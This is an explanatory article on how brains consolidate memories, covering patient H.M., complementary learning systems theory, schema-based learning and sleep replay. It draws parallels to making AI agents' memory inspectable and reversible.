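# Memory Consolidation in Brains and What It Suggests for Controllable Machine Memory

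## What do memory, consolidation and forgetting mean in brains and in AI systems?

Memory consolidation is the process that turns a new and easily disturbed memory into a stable one. Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker proposed the idea in 1900 to explain why, in their experiments with lists of nonsense syllables, further learning could interfere with what a person had learned shortly before. Neuroscientists now think that consolidation continues for hours in single connections between brain cells and for much longer across whole regions of the brain, and that much of it happens during sleep. Engineers who build AI systems have a related problem, because whatever a system picks up during a task is lost afterwards unless something moves it into a lasting store, and errors can be stored as easily as facts.

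### Neurons, synapses and memory traces

Brain cells called neurons pass signals to one another, mostly across gaps called synapses, which are some 20 to 40 nanometres wide. One neuron releases chemicals into the gap that excite or quieten the next. The Dana Foundation's fact sheet *Neurotransmission* (2023) gives a figure of about 86 billion neurons for the average male brain and a loose estimate of 150 trillion synapses. When two neurons repeatedly exchange signals, the synapse between them can grow stronger, so that the same signal afterwards produces a larger response. Neuroscientists call the lasting form of this strengthening long-term potentiation, and most regard it as a physical basis of learning.

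A memory trace, or engram, is the lasting physical change in a group of neurons that stores a particular memory. Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904 (Zaki and Cai, 2024, *Memory engram stability and flexibility*). Karl Lashley later spent decades removing pieces of brain from rats and monkeys to find where memory was stored. The more he removed, the worse the animals remembered, whichever region it came from, so he concluded that memory had no particular location. Researchers can now label the neurons that are active in a mouse during an experience, and many of the same neurons are active again when the mouse recalls it.

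The hippocampus and the neocortex are the brain regions that matter most for consolidation. Each half of the brain has a hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. The neocortex is the brain's large, folded outer sheet, which supports perception, language and planning.

Psychologists also sort memories by content. Episodic memory holds events from a particular time and place in a person's life, such as yesterday's lunch. Semantic memory holds facts without the occasion of learning them. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France could not say when they found out. Both are declarative, meaning that a person can consciously bring them to mind. Procedural memory is skill, like riding a bicycle, which people show by doing it. The distinction between declarative and procedural memory is more than a classification, because one surgical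 operation affected the two differently.

### Patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M. until his death in 2008, had epilepsy so severe that by the age of 27 he could not work. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. The seizures eased, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the psychologist Brenda Milner's examination of him in April 1955. He gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but his score on a standard memory scale was 67. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he could not name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten at all. His family had moved to another house on the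 same street ten months earlier, but he still knew only the old address.

H.M.'s immediate memory was sound. He could hold a conversation and repeat six or seven digits, and he once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously. When his attention shifted, he forgot both the number and the whole episode. In *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, Squire (2009) takes this as evidence that the brain separates immediate memory from long-term memory. H.M. could also learn skills. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, though at the end he did not remember ever trying the task.

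H.M.'s older memories led researchers to infer consolidation. Scoville and Milner found a partial loss reaching back three years before the operation (he had forgotten the death of a favourite uncle), but his early memories seemed normal. Marslen-Wilson and Teuber later tested him on the faces of people who had become famous in different decades. He did very badly on faces from the 1950s and 1960s, but on faces from before his surgery he did as well as other people his age, or better. So the older memories could not ultimately have been stored in the tissue he had lost, though he plainly needed that tissue to form new ones. The simplest explanation is that a memory depends on this part of the brain at first and, over some years, comes to depend on something else.

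H.M.'s case is weak support for a general theory because he was only one patient, and the surgeon had also removed his amygdala and some of the cortex beside the hippocampus, so the case alone could not show which structure mattered. Scoville and Milner found that a patient who lost the amygdala and the tissue around it but kept the hippocampus had excellent memory, whereas every patient whose operation damaged the hippocampal region on both sides had some impairment. Researchers also dispute the state of H.M.'s old memories. When tested in his seventies, he could not narrate a single childhood event from a specific time and place. Squire objects that brain scans from those years showed new damage elsewhere, and that memories intact in 1953 may have faded because he could not refresh them.

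*Memory Consolidation* (Squire, Genzel and colleagues, 2015) reviews a later, better-controlled study by Manns and colleagues of six patients whose damage was limited to the hippocampus. In a test on 250 news events from a 50-year period, these patients had lost memories only from the few years before their injury. Animal experiments allow more control because the experimenter decides when the damage occurs. Kim and Fanselow gave rats electric shocks in a chamber and destroyed the hippocampus either one day or 28 days later. When the rats returned to the chamber, those in the 28-day group still froze, while those in the one-day group showed no fear. Ordinary forgetting would produce the opposite pattern, because the older memory has had longer to fade. Researchers therefore usually treat the better survival of older memories as the strongest behavioural sign of consolidation.

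Older memories are not always spared. Rats that have learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water generally lose that memory after hippocampal damage, however old it is. In *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, the head of one rat laboratory writes that his group tried many versions of the fear experiment and never found older memories reliably spared. He concludes that a memory that needs the hippocampus at first always will. According to multiple trace theory, a compromise view, the neocortex can come to support the gist of an event, but the details need the hippocampus for as long as they last. Against this, Squire and colleagues cite five patients with damage to the hippocampus or the region around it who described events from early life in as much detail as healthy people did. The patients also said they truly remembered 87 per cent of these events, rather than just knowing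 about them, compared with 80 per cent for healthy people. By contrast, Park and Kaang (2026), in *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, report work in which switching off part of the hippocampus impaired fear memories more than six months old. It seems safe to say that dependence on the hippocampus often falls with time, but whether it falls to zero is unsettled, especially for detailed memories.

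### Two processes with one name

Neuroscientists use "consolidation" for two processes that run at very different speeds. Synaptic consolidation stabilises changed connections between neurons in the hours after learning. Experimenters can interrupt it with drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Zaki and Cai describe an experiment in which disrupting protein production during the first six hours after learning damaged the memory, but disrupting it later did not. They add that the side effects of such drugs have complicated the debate over when the brain needs new protein.

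Systems consolidation is the reorganisation of a memory over days to years so that it depends more on the neocortex and, on most accounts, less on the hippocampus. The evidence from H.M. and the rats concerns this process. According to Squire and colleagues, the neocortex takes in information from the moment of learning, and connections among its regions develop afterwards. This fits an experiment that Zaki and Cai discuss, in which blocking activity in the cortex during learning had no apparent effect on recall shortly afterwards but impaired recall weeks later. Textbooks often describe consolidation as a transfer from the hippocampus to the neocortex, which is slightly misleading. Complementary learning systems theory addresses why this arrangement evolved. It holds that a brain needs a fast learner for single episodes and a slow learner for general knowledge.

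Much of this work seems to happen offline, while the brain is not handling new tasks. Sleep is the obvious example because little information arrives from outside, though quiet rest may also serve. Sleep has two main phases. Non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep has three stages of increasing depth, and the deepest is called slow-wave sleep after the pattern it produces in recordings of brain activity. In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the eyes twitch, the muscles go limp and brain activity looks much as it does in waking. Most dreaming happens in this phase. A full cycle takes 80 to 100 minutes, and people go through four to six cycles a night, according to *How Sleep Works*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Slow-wave sleep is most plentiful early in the night and REM sleep late, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also describe in *Sleep EEG oscillations and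 synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*.

Forgetting is hard to define because a failure to recall something can have different causes. The memory trace may have weakened or vanished, or it may persist but the available cue doesn't retrieve it. In H.M.'s case, a lasting trace of the event probably never formed. These failures look the same from outside, so behaviour alone rarely shows whether a memory is gone.

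### Where an AI system keeps what it knows

The AI systems relevant here are mostly large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Each contains a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that hold the network's lasting knowledge. To set the weights during training, a computer gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then normally freeze the weights, so everyday use doesn't change them.

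A weight is loosely comparable to the strength of a synapse. As with synapses, a single fact typically depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts. This matters for control because nobody can read off what a network contains, as one could with a database, and because new training can damage old knowledge. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of old knowledge when developers train a network only on new material.

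During use, a model works from its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, any documents that came with it, and what the model has written so far. In recent models it can run to hundreds of thousands of words. When the session ends, the contents are lost unless another part of the system has saved them. A model with frozen weights and no other store is therefore rather like H.M. Its old knowledge stops at a certain date, and it can use new information during a session but retains none of it afterwards. It is more limited than H.M. in one way, because he got better at mirror drawing, while the frozen model gains no skill that outlasts the session.

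Developers work around this with external memory, which consists of notes, files or database entries that the system writes and reads outside its weights. At the start of a later session, software finds the entries that look relevant and copies them into the context window. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. Agents depend heavily on external memory because some return to the same project over days or weeks, and without notes they would start each session with no record of earlier work.

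An AI system can "forget" in several unrelated ways. Its context window may empty, someone may delete a file, a search may miss a note that still exists, or new training may overwrite what the weights held. A user who asks a company to make its assistant forget something may get any one of these.

### What it means to control a memory

A system's memory is controllable to the extent that the people responsible for the system can see, refuse, correct and reverse changes to it. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills reads in a fraudulent email that a supplier has switched banks, and it writes the new account number into its notes.

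To see the change, somebody at the company must be able to find out that the supplier's entry is different and that the new number came from an email. A stored item's provenance is a record of where it came from and what it derives from. To refuse the change, the company must stop it before it affects a payment. This is possible only if the change is held for a time as a candidate update, which the system has computed but which does not yet influence anything. To correct the entry, the company replaces only the false account number and leaves the rest alone. Reversal, or rollback, returns the memory to an earlier saved state. To be of much use, it must also undo whatever the agent has since built on the false number, such as a payment schedule.

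A system can offer some of these abilities without the others. A log of every change lets people see what happened but doesn't let them prevent it. A backup lets people undo changes, but restoring it also discards anything useful the system has stored since. The abilities also depend on how the memory is stored. A person can read a note and edit one line of it. When the memory is in a model's weights, restoring a saved copy is easy, but it is much harder to work out what a round of training changed or to correct one fact without disturbing others.

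When memory has two stages, quick capture and then lasting storage, there is an interval in which a change exists but is not yet permanent. In brains that interval lasts from hours to years, and in a machine the designer can choose its length. The interval may be a useful place to exercise the four abilities. The proposal is to add a checkpoint there, where a person or another program examines each candidate update before it becomes permanent. In the example, however, the agent can pay the fraudster within minutes of reading the email, while the account number is still only in its context window, so a checkpoint before lasting storage would come too late to stop that payment.

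## Why would a brain need both a fast and a slow learner?

If lasting memories end up in the neocortex, it is puzzling that a brain first stores them elsewhere, and more puzzling that the change can take years. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) tried to explain both facts in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They studied artificial neural networks that learned general knowledge well but lost it when they had to learn something new quickly. They argued that any brain that learns by adjusting connections faces the same difficulty. Their solution became known as complementary learning systems theory.

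### How overlap helps and harms

In 1990, David Rumelhart built a small network to learn facts about living things. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it had to switch on the correct completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". The activity of eight units between input and output served as the network's internal code for each concept, which it learned during training. McClelland and colleagues retrained the network by running through the whole set of facts 500 times and adjusting the weights slightly after each fact. After 25 passes the codes were still arbitrary, and the oak's was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. After 200 passes the codes separated plants from animals, and after 500 they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

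Because similar things had similar codes, the network could generalise to cases it hadn't been trained on. When the experimenters added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, it gave the sparrow a code like those of the robin and the canary. It then answered the other questions about sparrows correctly when the answer was the same for both of those birds.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had meanwhile found a serious failure in networks of this type. In a standard memory experiment, people learn a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as locomotive–banana. After learning the second list as well as they can, they still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right. This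 is catastrophic forgetting, which psychologists often call catastrophic interference.

A single artificial neuron with two weights can show the cause. Its output is y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Item A is the input x = (1, 0) with a target output of 1, and item B is x = (0.6, 0.8) with a target of 0. The neuron starts at w = (1, 0), so it already gets A right, but it outputs 0.6 for B. The usual learning rule multiplies the error (target minus output) by the input and adds the result to the weights. One full correction on B therefore adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), and the weights become (0.64, −0.48). The neuron now gets B right, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

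| Step | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Train on B | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Train on A | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.22 |
| Train on B | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 |
| After many alternations | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The damage to A equals the error on B multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs, x_A·x_B. Both are 0.6, so the damage is 0.36. The same overlap produces generalisation, because it is why training on A affected the unit's output for B. If B had been (0, 1), with no overlap, training on B would have left A untouched, but training on A would not have helped with B.

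Alternating between the items solves the problem. Each round cuts the error on A to 36 per cent of what it was, and the weights approach (1, −0.75), which fits both. Training on B alone doesn't lead to those weights, because infinitely many pairs of weights give 0 for B and the rule stops at the nearest one.

McClelland and colleagues showed the same contrast in Rumelhart's network by adding the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained the network on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with everything else, it learned much more slowly, with only a slight hint of interference. For evidence from living brains, they relied on a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who had found that highly repetitive movement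 tasks blurred the distinctions between neurons in the relevant sensory cortex and led to a loss of coordination in the limb, which therapists could correct with mixed exercises. This finding is suggestive, but it concerns movement and touch rather than memory for facts.

The steps must be small as well as mixed, because each experience is a single sample of how the world behaves. A weight that moves all the way to fit the latest sample reflects only that sample, but one that moves a hundredth of the way each time settles near an average over the last hundred or so. Small steps also help in networks with several layers, where the best value for one weight depends on the values of the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo one another.

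Researchers had already found that they could reduce catastrophic forgetting by giving items more distinct codes. But Robert French pointed out that the network then lost much of its ability to use what items have in common. McClelland and colleagues concluded that a brain does better with two systems, a slow one with overlapping codes for general knowledge and a fast one with separate codes for single episodes.

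### Separate codes in the hippocampus

A neural code is sparse when only a small share of neurons is active at once. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) estimate this share for the regions through which information enters the hippocampus. About 7 to 10 per cent of neurons respond to a given input in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway, compared with about 0.5 to 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus, the next region along, and about 2.5 per cent in a region called CA3. Sparse codes for different experiences usually share few neurons. If two experiences each activate a random 1 per cent of the neurons, on average only 1 per cent of the neurons activated by one are also activated by the other.

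Similar experiences are a harder case, because their inputs are far from random. The hippocampus appears to deal with them by pattern separation, which makes similar patterns of activity more distinct. Kumaran and colleagues illustrate this with five input cells and ten output cells, one for each possible pair of inputs. Each output cell fires only if both of its inputs are active. If one experience activates inputs 1, 2 and 3, and another activates 1, 2 and 4, they share two of their three active inputs (67 per cent) but only one of their three active outputs (33 per cent), the cell for the pair 1 and 2. Output cells that need larger combinations would reduce the overlap further, and the rodent dentate gyrus has room for many combinations, with about a million cells receiving input from some 200,000. Damage there impairs an animal's ability to learn different responses in two very similar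 places, but not in two dissimilar ones.

A separately stored memory is useful only if the brain can retrieve it. Pattern completion does this by recovering a whole stored pattern from part of it. When an animal meets a lion at a watering hole, connections strengthen among the active CA3 neurons. Later, the sight of the watering hole activates some of those neurons, which activate the rest, including the ones that code for the lion. Completion can conflict with separation, because an input that resembles a stored pattern could either retrieve that pattern or be stored as a new memory. In models of CA3, the input retrieves the stored pattern if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise starts a new memory.

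The fast system can therefore distinguish one lion from another after a single encounter. But its capacity is limited, and its separate codes are poor at capturing what lions have in common. The neocortex learns these common features, and replay is supposed to train it. In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus reactivates a stored episode during rest or sleep, the episode's pattern reappears in the neocortex, and connections there change a little. Other experiences occur between replays, so the new material is mixed with the old, as the penguin facts were in the successful training. McClelland and colleagues call the hippocampal system the "teacher" of the neocortex. At the time, they had recordings of replay inside the rat hippocampus but little direct evidence that it reached the neocortex.

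The table of weights shows a gap in this account, because alternation works only if A is available to train on again, and a brain cannot count on repeating its old experiences. According to Kumaran and colleagues, which old memories the brain mixes with the new ones is still an open question. They may be other recent episodes still in the hippocampus, or older ones that resemble the new event. The neocortex may also generate patterns from its own general knowledge, without a record of the original experience.

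Traces in the hippocampus also decay. If they fade faster than the neocortex can learn from their replay, an event's unique details are lost and only what it shares with other events survives. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. After replays in many different contexts, the person may remember Armstrong's words but forget the party. The theory predicts that the neocortex will eventually retain the party too if the replays regularly include it.

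### New material that fits old knowledge

The original theory predicted that all consolidation would be slow. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, found an exception. They trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with six small wells of sand, each assigned to a different flavour of food. On each trial, a rat tasted one flavour in a start box and then had to run to that flavour's well, the only one that held food. The rats took several weeks to learn the six pairs of flavours and places. The experimenters then replaced two pairs with new ones and gave the rats one trial on each. The rats remembered both new pairs the next day. Surgeons destroyed about 90 per cent of the hippocampus only 48 hours after that single trial, and the rats still remembered the new pairs. They could not learn any further pairs, so the operation had worked.

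Tse and colleagues attributed the speed to a schema, an organised body of knowledge into which new items fit. To test whether familiarity with the arena could explain it instead, they trained a separate group of rats in two rooms, one where the pairs stayed the same and one where they changed every two sessions. The rats knew both rooms well, but they retained new pairs for a day only in the room with stable pairs. The timing of the operation also mattered, as the memory was gone when the operation came three hours after the trial instead of 48.

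This does not prove that the memory moved. The neocortex might have stored the new pairs during learning and then needed some hours of ordinary synaptic consolidation, which an early operation could disrupt. In *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008), the same group rejected a similar interpretation, but agreed that the two accounts make different predictions and outlined experiments to decide between them. Their follow-up, *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), found that when the rats learned new pairs, certain genes in their prefrontal cortex became much more active. Drugs aimed at that area blocked both learning new pairs and recalling old ones. Whichever interpretation is correct, the neocortex is involved early, so a strict division into a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex is too simple.

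Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory accordingly. They point out that the penguin simulation had used information that contradicted what the network knew. A later simulation with the same architecture compared a new bird that flies with a new bird that swims instead. The network learned about the flying bird rapidly and without damaging older knowledge, but it needed slow, mixed training to learn about the swimming bird. The learning rate was equally small in both cases, but an already organised network gets a clearer signal about how to change its weights when the new item fits what it knows. In the two-weight example, a target of 0.6 for B would have needed no change. Under the revised theory, the speed of learning in the neocortex depends on what is already there, and rapid learning is dangerous mainly when the new material conflicts with it.

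This result makes it harder to use the interval before consolidation for checking. The interval is shortest for material that appears to fit what is already stored, which includes plausible falsehoods. For example, a false new account number for a supplier would fit into an existing list of suppliers and account numbers.

Kumaran and colleagues made two other changes. They proposed that the hippocampus does not replay experiences in proportion to how often they occurred. A child who has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive dog should replay the frightening encounter disproportionately often, so that the neocortex learns from it. They suggest that this process runs out of control in post-traumatic stress disorder. They also gave the hippocampus some role in generalisation. People who learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C can often infer soon afterwards that A is linked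 to C, and the hippocampus contributes to this. It may do so using separate memories of the two pairs, if A activates the memory of A with B, which activates B, which activates the memory of B with C. Experiments have not yet settled whether the brain makes the link this way at retrieval or stores a combined memory during learning.

### When consolidation should stop

Both versions of the theory assume that moving more into the neocortex is better, as long as it happens gradually enough. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is true only in a predictable world. In its model, a "teacher" represents the environment and produces examples, each with some input numbers and an output that follows a fixed rule plus random noise. A "student" represents the neocortex and is a linear unit like the one above, but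 with 100 weights. A "notebook" represents the hippocampus and stores each example in one step as a sparse pattern, with 5 per cent of its 2,000 units active. Offline, the notebook reactivates stored examples at random, and the student changes its weights slightly to reduce its error on them.

Sun and colleagues varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variation in the output that comes from the rule divided by the variation that comes from chance. Without noise, continued replay improved both the student's memory of old examples and its predictions for new ones. At a ratio of 4, its memory kept improving, but its predictions improved at first and then got worse. When noise dominated, at a ratio of 0.05, even a little replay could do harm. The notebook recalled the examples accurately throughout but was little use for prediction, because a new input of 100 numbers is almost always far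 from every stored one.

The deterioration is an example of overfitting, in which a learner fits the noise in its data along with the pattern. Suppose the true rule for items A and B is w = (1, 0), so that B's output should have been 0.6 and the recorded 0 was a fluke. A student that starts at (0, 0) and trains on both items in small steps ends at (1, −0.75). It reproduces both records, but for the new input (0, 1) it gives −0.75 when the right answer is 0. The squared distance between its weights and the true ones, a fair measure of its error on new inputs, starts at 1, falls to about 0.15 when the weights are near (0.71, −0.26), and then rises to 0.56. The student would have done best to stop near that low point, before it had learned B exactly.

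So Sun and colleagues propose that consolidation should stop when more of it would make predictions worse. The details that the student has not absorbed remain in the notebook, which would explain why some memories depend on the hippocampus permanently. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Regularities, such as birds catching fish and strawberries being sweet, are worth consolidating. She may also remember, as part of the day, that her father's shirt matched the strawberries, but she should not learn from this coincidence. Even an arbitrary fact can be worth consolidating if it is predictable. The name of France's capital is arbitrary but perfectly reliable, so the model treats it as noise-free and consolidates it fully.

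The learner cannot see the true rule, so it is hard to know when to stop training. One method is to keep 10 to 20 per cent of the stored examples out of training, test the student on them regularly, and stop when its error on them begins to rise. Another is to watch how quickly the student learns at first, because it makes faster early progress on predictable material. Sun and colleagues would be surprised if a brain set experiences aside in this way, and they do not claim to know what it does instead. An engineer could easily hold examples back and use the test as a checkpoint on learning. But the test only measures how well the student predicts those examples, so the student will pass even if the same false claim appears in both the training examples and the ones held back.

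Under the model, a brain that estimated reliability well would also consolidate a frequently repeated falsehood less than a rare remark from a wise source. If it instead used repetition as a rough guide to reliability, it would consolidate the falsehood more.

The model is an attractive account of real brains, but it is only loosely tied to the evidence. It can reproduce the conflicting results from patients and animals with hippocampal damage. In the model, older memories survive better if the experiences were predictable, while memories of all ages are lost equally if they were unpredictable. But nobody can yet measure how predictable an experiment was for a rat, so it is easier to fit the model to past results than to use them to refute it. Memory and prediction also do not always conflict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some machine-learning methods fit their training data exactly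 and still generalise well.

### Theories in which the hippocampus stays involved

Other researchers had already argued that the hippocampus is permanently necessary, at least for memories of episodes. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* explains that, according to multiple trace theory, every retrieval lays down a new trace in both the hippocampus and the neocortex, so a frequently recalled memory exists in many versions. Park and Kaang describe another view, in which groups of neurons in the two regions keep working together however old the memory is.

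Contextual binding theory departs more sharply from the standard account, in which the hippocampus and neocortex hold the same memory at different times. *A contextual binding theory of episodic memory* (Yonelinas, Ranganath and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the hippocampus ties each item to its context, meaning the place, the time and the person's state of mind, and that episodic memory always depends on this tie. In this theory, the neocortex supports general knowledge and a sense of familiarity, so the two regions hold different kinds of memory.

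On this view, most forgetting comes from interference between events with similar contexts. This gives another explanation for the original evidence for consolidation, Müller and Pilzecker's 1900 finding that new material does the most harm soon after learning. Context drifts slowly, so events close together in time share more of it. Yonelinas and colleagues add that material learned shortly *before* a list also interferes with it. Consolidation theory does not predict this, because the list has not yet begun to consolidate. Interference also shrinks when people learn the competing material in a different room. On this account, sleep may help memory simply because people take in little new material while asleep.

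Their review of patients supports a division by type of memory. Most people with damage confined to the hippocampus perform normally on tests of famous faces and public events from before the injury. On tests of personal episodes, losses are more common and tend to be similar for recent and remote periods. Brain scans of healthy people most often show equal hippocampal activity for old and new episodes. The evidence from rats is more mixed, as the platform and fear experiments showed. Yonelinas and colleagues suggest that where older memories do survive better, it is because those memories have had more chances to be recalled and stored again in a form that the neocortex can support. This explanation is reasonable, but it is close to consolidation, and it makes the two theories hard to tell apart with such experiments.

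The standard account has been moving in the same direction. Chen and colleagues describe newer versions in which a memory changes in quality as it is reorganised and the hippocampus can remain engaged. According to *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, in all the theories the hippocampus binds together the neocortical neurons that were active during an event and later acts as an index whose activation brings back the memory of it. The theories differ on whether the index ever becomes unnecessary.

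The argument from overlap does not depend on whether the hippocampus is permanently necessary for remembering episodes. A neocortex that held only general knowledge would still have to build it gradually from mixed experience, and would need another system to hold single events. If the hippocampus is permanently necessary, McClelland and colleagues were wrong about the narrower claim that enough replay could let the man who watched the moon landing remember his grandfather's party without his hippocampus.

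## What happens to memories during sleep, and how strong is the evidence?

In complementary learning systems theory, replay trains the neocortex. The leading account of how this works in sleep, active systems consolidation, holds that the hippocampus replays recent experience in short bursts during NREM sleep, and that slower rhythms time those bursts to reach the neocortex when its synapses can easily change. Experiments on rats and mice support much of this account. The evidence from people is weaker, and recent findings suggest that replay depends less on sleep, and less on the hippocampus, than many researchers had assumed.

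### Replay and the rhythms around it

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, which each fire mainly when the animal is in one particular spot. As the rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in a regular order, so an experimenter who has mapped them can work out the route from the firing alone. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards. According to *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep’s Function on Memory and Cognition*, a later study by Skaggs and McNaughton found that the cells fired in the same order as before. Cells might fire together again only because some stay excitable after heavy use, but a repeated order is hard to explain unless the brain has stored something about the route.

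Widloski and Foster (2025) report in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* that replay is about 20 times as fast as the animal's own movement, so a four-second run takes a fifth of a second. This compression may itself be useful, because synapses strengthen most readily when two neurons fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other, and a running rat usually takes much longer than that to move between places.

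Researchers have found most replay during sharp-wave ripples. Neurons in CA3 send a surge of excitation (the sharp wave) to neighbouring CA1, where neurons respond with a burst of very fast firing (the ripple). The event lasts roughly 40 to 150 milliseconds. Only a minority of ripples in sleep contain detectable replay of a recent task. Two slower rhythms accompany ripples in NREM sleep.

| Rhythm | Where it arises | Waves per second in people | Proposed contribution |
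|---|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation | Mainly the neocortex | About 0.8 | Alternates between an "up-state", when cortical neurons fire readily, and a quiet "down-state" |
| Sleep spindle | The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, in a loop with the neocortex | 12–16 | Lets calcium into cortical neurons, which may help their synapses change |
| Sharp-wave ripple | The hippocampus | 80–120 | Reactivates recent memories |

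The three rhythms fit inside one another. *Spindle-locked ripples mediate memory reactivation during human NREM sleep* (Schreiner, Griffiths et al., 2024) describes the usual sequence. A slow oscillation enters its up-state and sets off a spindle in the thalamus. Ripples tend to occur in the troughs of the spindle's waves, when neurons are most excitable. A slow oscillation lasts a little over a second and a single spindle wave lasts 60 to 80 milliseconds, so a short ripple can fit within one spindle wave. If the timing is right, a replayed pattern reaches the neocortex just when the receiving neurons are active and their synapses are ready to change.

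The neocortex and hippocampus influence each other, although this sequence suggests that the neocortex sets the timing. Swanson, Chinigò and Levenstein (2025), in *Topography of putative bi-directional interaction*, found that the switch from a down-state to an up-state can trigger ripples, and that ripples can trigger down-states, which then spread across large areas of cortex. This makes it hard to tell from timing alone which region drives the process. Chen and colleagues also consider it unresolved which of these events causes which effect on memory.

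### Experiments that change the ripples

To test whether replay helps memory or is only a by-product of learning, experimenters have to remove or strengthen ripples while leaving the rest of sleep alone. In a closed-loop experiment, a computer monitors the hippocampus and delivers a brief pulse of electricity or light as soon as a ripple begins. Control animals receive the same pulses after a short delay, when the ripple is over, so any difference between the groups comes from the timing of the pulses and not from the stimulation itself.

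In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used this method on rats that had to remember which three arms of an eight-armed maze held food. The researchers cut ripples short during the hour of sleep and rest after each day's training, and these rats performed worse than controls. *Window to the soul* (Chang and Tang, 2025) cites this study among several in which disrupting ripples throughout NREM sleep impaired memory. An independent experiment, *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010), used each rat as its own control. The rats learned two similar navigation tasks every day and rested after each, but the experimenters disrupted ripple activity after only one. The rats learned that task more slowly.

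*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* later applied the method to the rapid, schema-based learning that Tse and colleagues discovered. Disrupting ripples during the sleep and rest after learning interfered with this rapid learning. So even material that fits what an animal already knows may need some offline processing, although the experiment used only four rats.

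Disruption is imprecise because each pulse also interrupts whatever else the hippocampus is doing at that moment. Lengthening ripples is more informative, since random interference is unlikely to improve an animal's memory. In 2019, another team gave rats a light-sensitive protein in their CA1 neurons and shone a light for a tenth of a second whenever a ripple began, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. The rats were learning to alternate between the left and right arms of an M-shaped maze, so after a 20-second wait in the middle they had to remember which side they had visited last. With longer ripples, they chose correctly more often and needed fewer days to reach 80 per cent correct. The same light at a random delay after the ripple had no such effect. When the team cut ripples short in five of the rats, performance fell.

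Recordings from these rats suggest why longer ripples helped. The light made additional, normally quieter neurons fire as well as the same ones as before, and more of these additional neurons represented the side arms the rat had to choose between. The new activity also continued the sequence that the ripple had begun, whereas light at random moments produced activity with little information about the maze. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the content of a ripple matters. But the rats were awake and had to remember something for less than a minute, so it is poor evidence about sleep, though reviews of sleep often cite it.

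*Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation* (2025) provided the missing test of whether boosting ripples during sleep improves memory. It found that unusually large ripples accompanied reactivation in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex of mice, and that these ripples became more common in sleep after the mice had learned something new. When the experimenters used light to boost ripples during sleep, reactivation increased in both regions and the mice later remembered better. Neuroscience News reports that the technique also worked in mice engineered to have cognitive deficits. This is the most direct evidence so far that ripples in sleep help to consolidate memories.

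Ripples in waking animals seem to matter for some tasks but not for others. Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, report that disrupting these ripples had no effect on memory in rats that repeatedly had to memorise new places. The number of ripples is also not a reliable measure of replay. Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, recorded from rats for about 12 hours after they had explored a new maze. Rats kept awake had ripples at least as often as sleeping rats, but less replay. Sleep may therefore affect what happens within ripples more than how many there are.

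### Old and new memories in the same sleep

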